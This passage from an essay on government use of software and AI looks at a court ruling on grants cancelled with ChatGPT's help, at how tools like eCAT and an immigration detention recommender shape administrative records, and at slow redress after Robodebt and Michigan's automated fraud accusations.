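ChatGPT is among the most opaque software, but McMahon did not need to know how it had reached its answers because she had the question, the answers and the testimony of the people who used them. Ascher (2026) points out in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that the exchange revealed the government's motive with a bluntness that is extremely rare in constitutional cases. An official who reads a file and dislikes it may leave nothing in writing. But a more careful official could have asked ChatGPT which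 grants "fit the agency's priorities least" and left a record much harder to attack.

The ruling establishes, at least in one federal court, that an agency that adopts a chatbot's reasons has to defend them as its own. It does not forbid agencies to use chatbots, and the cancellations would also have been unlawful if Fox had sorted the grants by hand in the same way. Ascher advises agencies to use language models only for work that an official can properly check.

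The government appealed in July. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued, told grant recipients that the government still had to comply during the appeal. In November the US Supreme Court declined to review a similar case from California, in which researchers objected to the use of keywords to choose which grants to cancel. According to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*, this leaves in place a ruling that such cancellations probably violate free speech, but the justices have not decided the question.

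### When software shapes the record

McMahon could tell that documents were missing, so she could order the government to search for them. But software can produce a record that looks complete even when something is missing. Examiners who decide American disability claims must use eCAT, a program that takes them through the legal test screen by screen and then generates the official explanation of their decision. Talbert argues that if the program omits a lawful line of reasoning, the explanation will omit it too. A judge who reads the explanation will assume that the examiner considered and rejected that reasoning, or that nobody thought of it.

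American immigration officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. The agency removed "release" as a possible recommendation, and one study that Talbert cites estimated that this halved releases. A judge reviewing a single file would see a recommendation to detain, but not that the tool could not have recommended release. A full log of each case would not reveal this either, because it would record what the software did but not which options its designers had removed.

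Talbert wants agencies to disclose which options a program offers, in what order, and what it puts in the official record. He also wants them to consider consulting the public before closing off a lawful option. The proposal would apply only when officials have to use the software, the software limits how they may reason, and its output becomes part of the record that courts read. Agencies could follow it without publishing any code. Appeals reduce the problem for disability claims, because a claimant who appeals far enough gets a new hearing before a judge who can consider the missing argument, but they don't help people who accept the first refusal.

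### Redress after the harm

In Michigan, a settlement came nine years after the first automated fraud accusations against unemployed people. In Australia, the second Robodebt settlement came 11 years after the scheme went to Cabinet. Courts are ordinarily slow, but opacity adds to the delay. People take time to discover that software was involved and that others have the same problem, and then they have to fight for the documents. In the humanities case, the first incomplete record alone delayed disclosure of the facts for months.

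Judges can act earlier with a temporary order. McMahon suspended the cancellations in the summer of 2025 and stopped the government from spending the money on anything else. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she did not order it to pay the recipients, because she thought only a different court, which hears money claims against the government, could do so. Her final judgment did not require immediate payment either. In July, Veltman (2026) reported in *NEH announces $41M in new grants* that it was still unclear when the money would arrive.

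For benefits, the best protection against delay is still the rule in *Goldberg* that the agency must keep paying until the claimant has had a hearing. The agency then bears the cost of waiting and has a reason to hurry. Compensation years later is worth much less. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, had a $60,000 fellowship to write a book during 2025, which required her to take leave from her teaching job. DOGE cancelled the rest of the money that April. By the time McMahon ruled in her favour, her year of leave had been over for four months.
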